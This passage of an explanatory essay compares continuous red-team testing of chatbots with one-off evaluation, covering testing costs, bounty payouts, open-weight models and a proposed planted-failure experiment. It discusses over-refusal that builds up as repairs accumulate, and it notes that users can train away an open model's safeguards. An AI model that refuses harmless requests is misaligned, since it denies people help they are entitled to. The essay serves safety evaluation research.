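Continuous testing costs money for as long as it runs, and the computing may cost less than the human review. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 prompts a week and its grader wrongly flags 2 percent of the answers. People would have to check about 3,100 false alarms a year, which would take roughly 100 hours at two minutes each.

The cost of finding new attacks varies widely. A weekly AutoRISE search would cost about $6,000 a year, while Anthropic's first private bounty for its Constitutional Classifiers paid out $95,000, not including the cost of checking reports. Clinicians, local reviewers and engineers to make the repairs would cost far more than the prompts. A small company may get more from one careful evaluation and a test after each change than from a monthly search it can't afford to follow up.

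A more serious objection is that continuous testing can lead a model to refuse more harmless requests. Each failure that testers find creates pressure to block something, while a person who gets an unnecessary refusal often just leaves. If every repair raised over-refusal by 0.1 percentage points, one repair a week would add about five points in a year, even though no single repair would look unreasonable.

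Developers can prevent much of this by setting a limit on over-refusal for every repair. A one-off evaluation can also lead to over-refusal, because a developer that doesn't expect to adjust its safeguards later has reason to make them very strict at launch. A developer that tests continuously can loosen them as it learns which requests are harmless. Anthropic set out to loosen Fable 5's classifiers in this way, but the repair after the model's withdrawal made them stricter for ordinary coding.

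### Models that a developer can't recall

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and train away its safeguards. If the developer finds a failure after release, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. The developer also can't see most conversations or turn off a feature. OpenAI restored an older GPT-4o in about a day, which it couldn't have done with copies on other people's computers.

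Developers of open models have nearly all their chances to prevent harm before release. They therefore have reason to run several rounds of attack and repair before release, as Microsoft did with Phi-3, rather than a single evaluation. Testers should also remove an open model's safeguards and see what it can do without them, because some users will remove them too.

Testing after release still has some value. Companies that offer the model through their own websites can add safety classifiers, change the system prompt or replace the version they run. The original developer can warn them about new jailbreaks and use what it learns to decide whether to publish the next model's weights. None of these measures stops someone who has already downloaded the model from using it to make abusive pictures at home.

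### Looking for a fair comparison

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of continuous testing and one-off evaluation for content safety. A developer may have run one privately, but the public evidence comes from individual failures and from experiments that tested something else. For example, the contest between Anvil and the bounty participants compared attackers rather than testing schedules, and the Phi-3 repairs all came before release.

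Software security has much more experience with continuous testing, but it helps less with this comparison than one might expect. Google's OSS-Fuzz service has tested open-source programs continuously since 2016 and has found thousands of vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that continuous testing finds real flaws, but it doesn't show how many of them a single thorough test would have found for the same money. Comparing companies that test often with companies that don't is also misleading, because the frequent testers probably spend more on security overall. Frequent testers may even appear less safe, since they find more of their own flaws.

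Even a good result from security would apply only partly to chatbots, because fixes to them are less reliable and can make them refuse harmless questions.

A developer could compare the two approaches fairly by planting known failures in private copies of its product, some present from the start and others arriving with later updates. One team would spend its whole budget before the simulated launch, and another would spread the same budget over the following six months. The budgets need to be equal because otherwise the experiment would mainly show that more testing finds more failures. The developer would record how many planted failures each team found, how long each team took to find them, and how many harmless requests the repaired product refused. The experiment would need about 55 planted failures per team to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if one team found 50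 percent of them and the other found 75 percent. The main difficulty would be planting failures that resemble the ones nobody has thought of yet.
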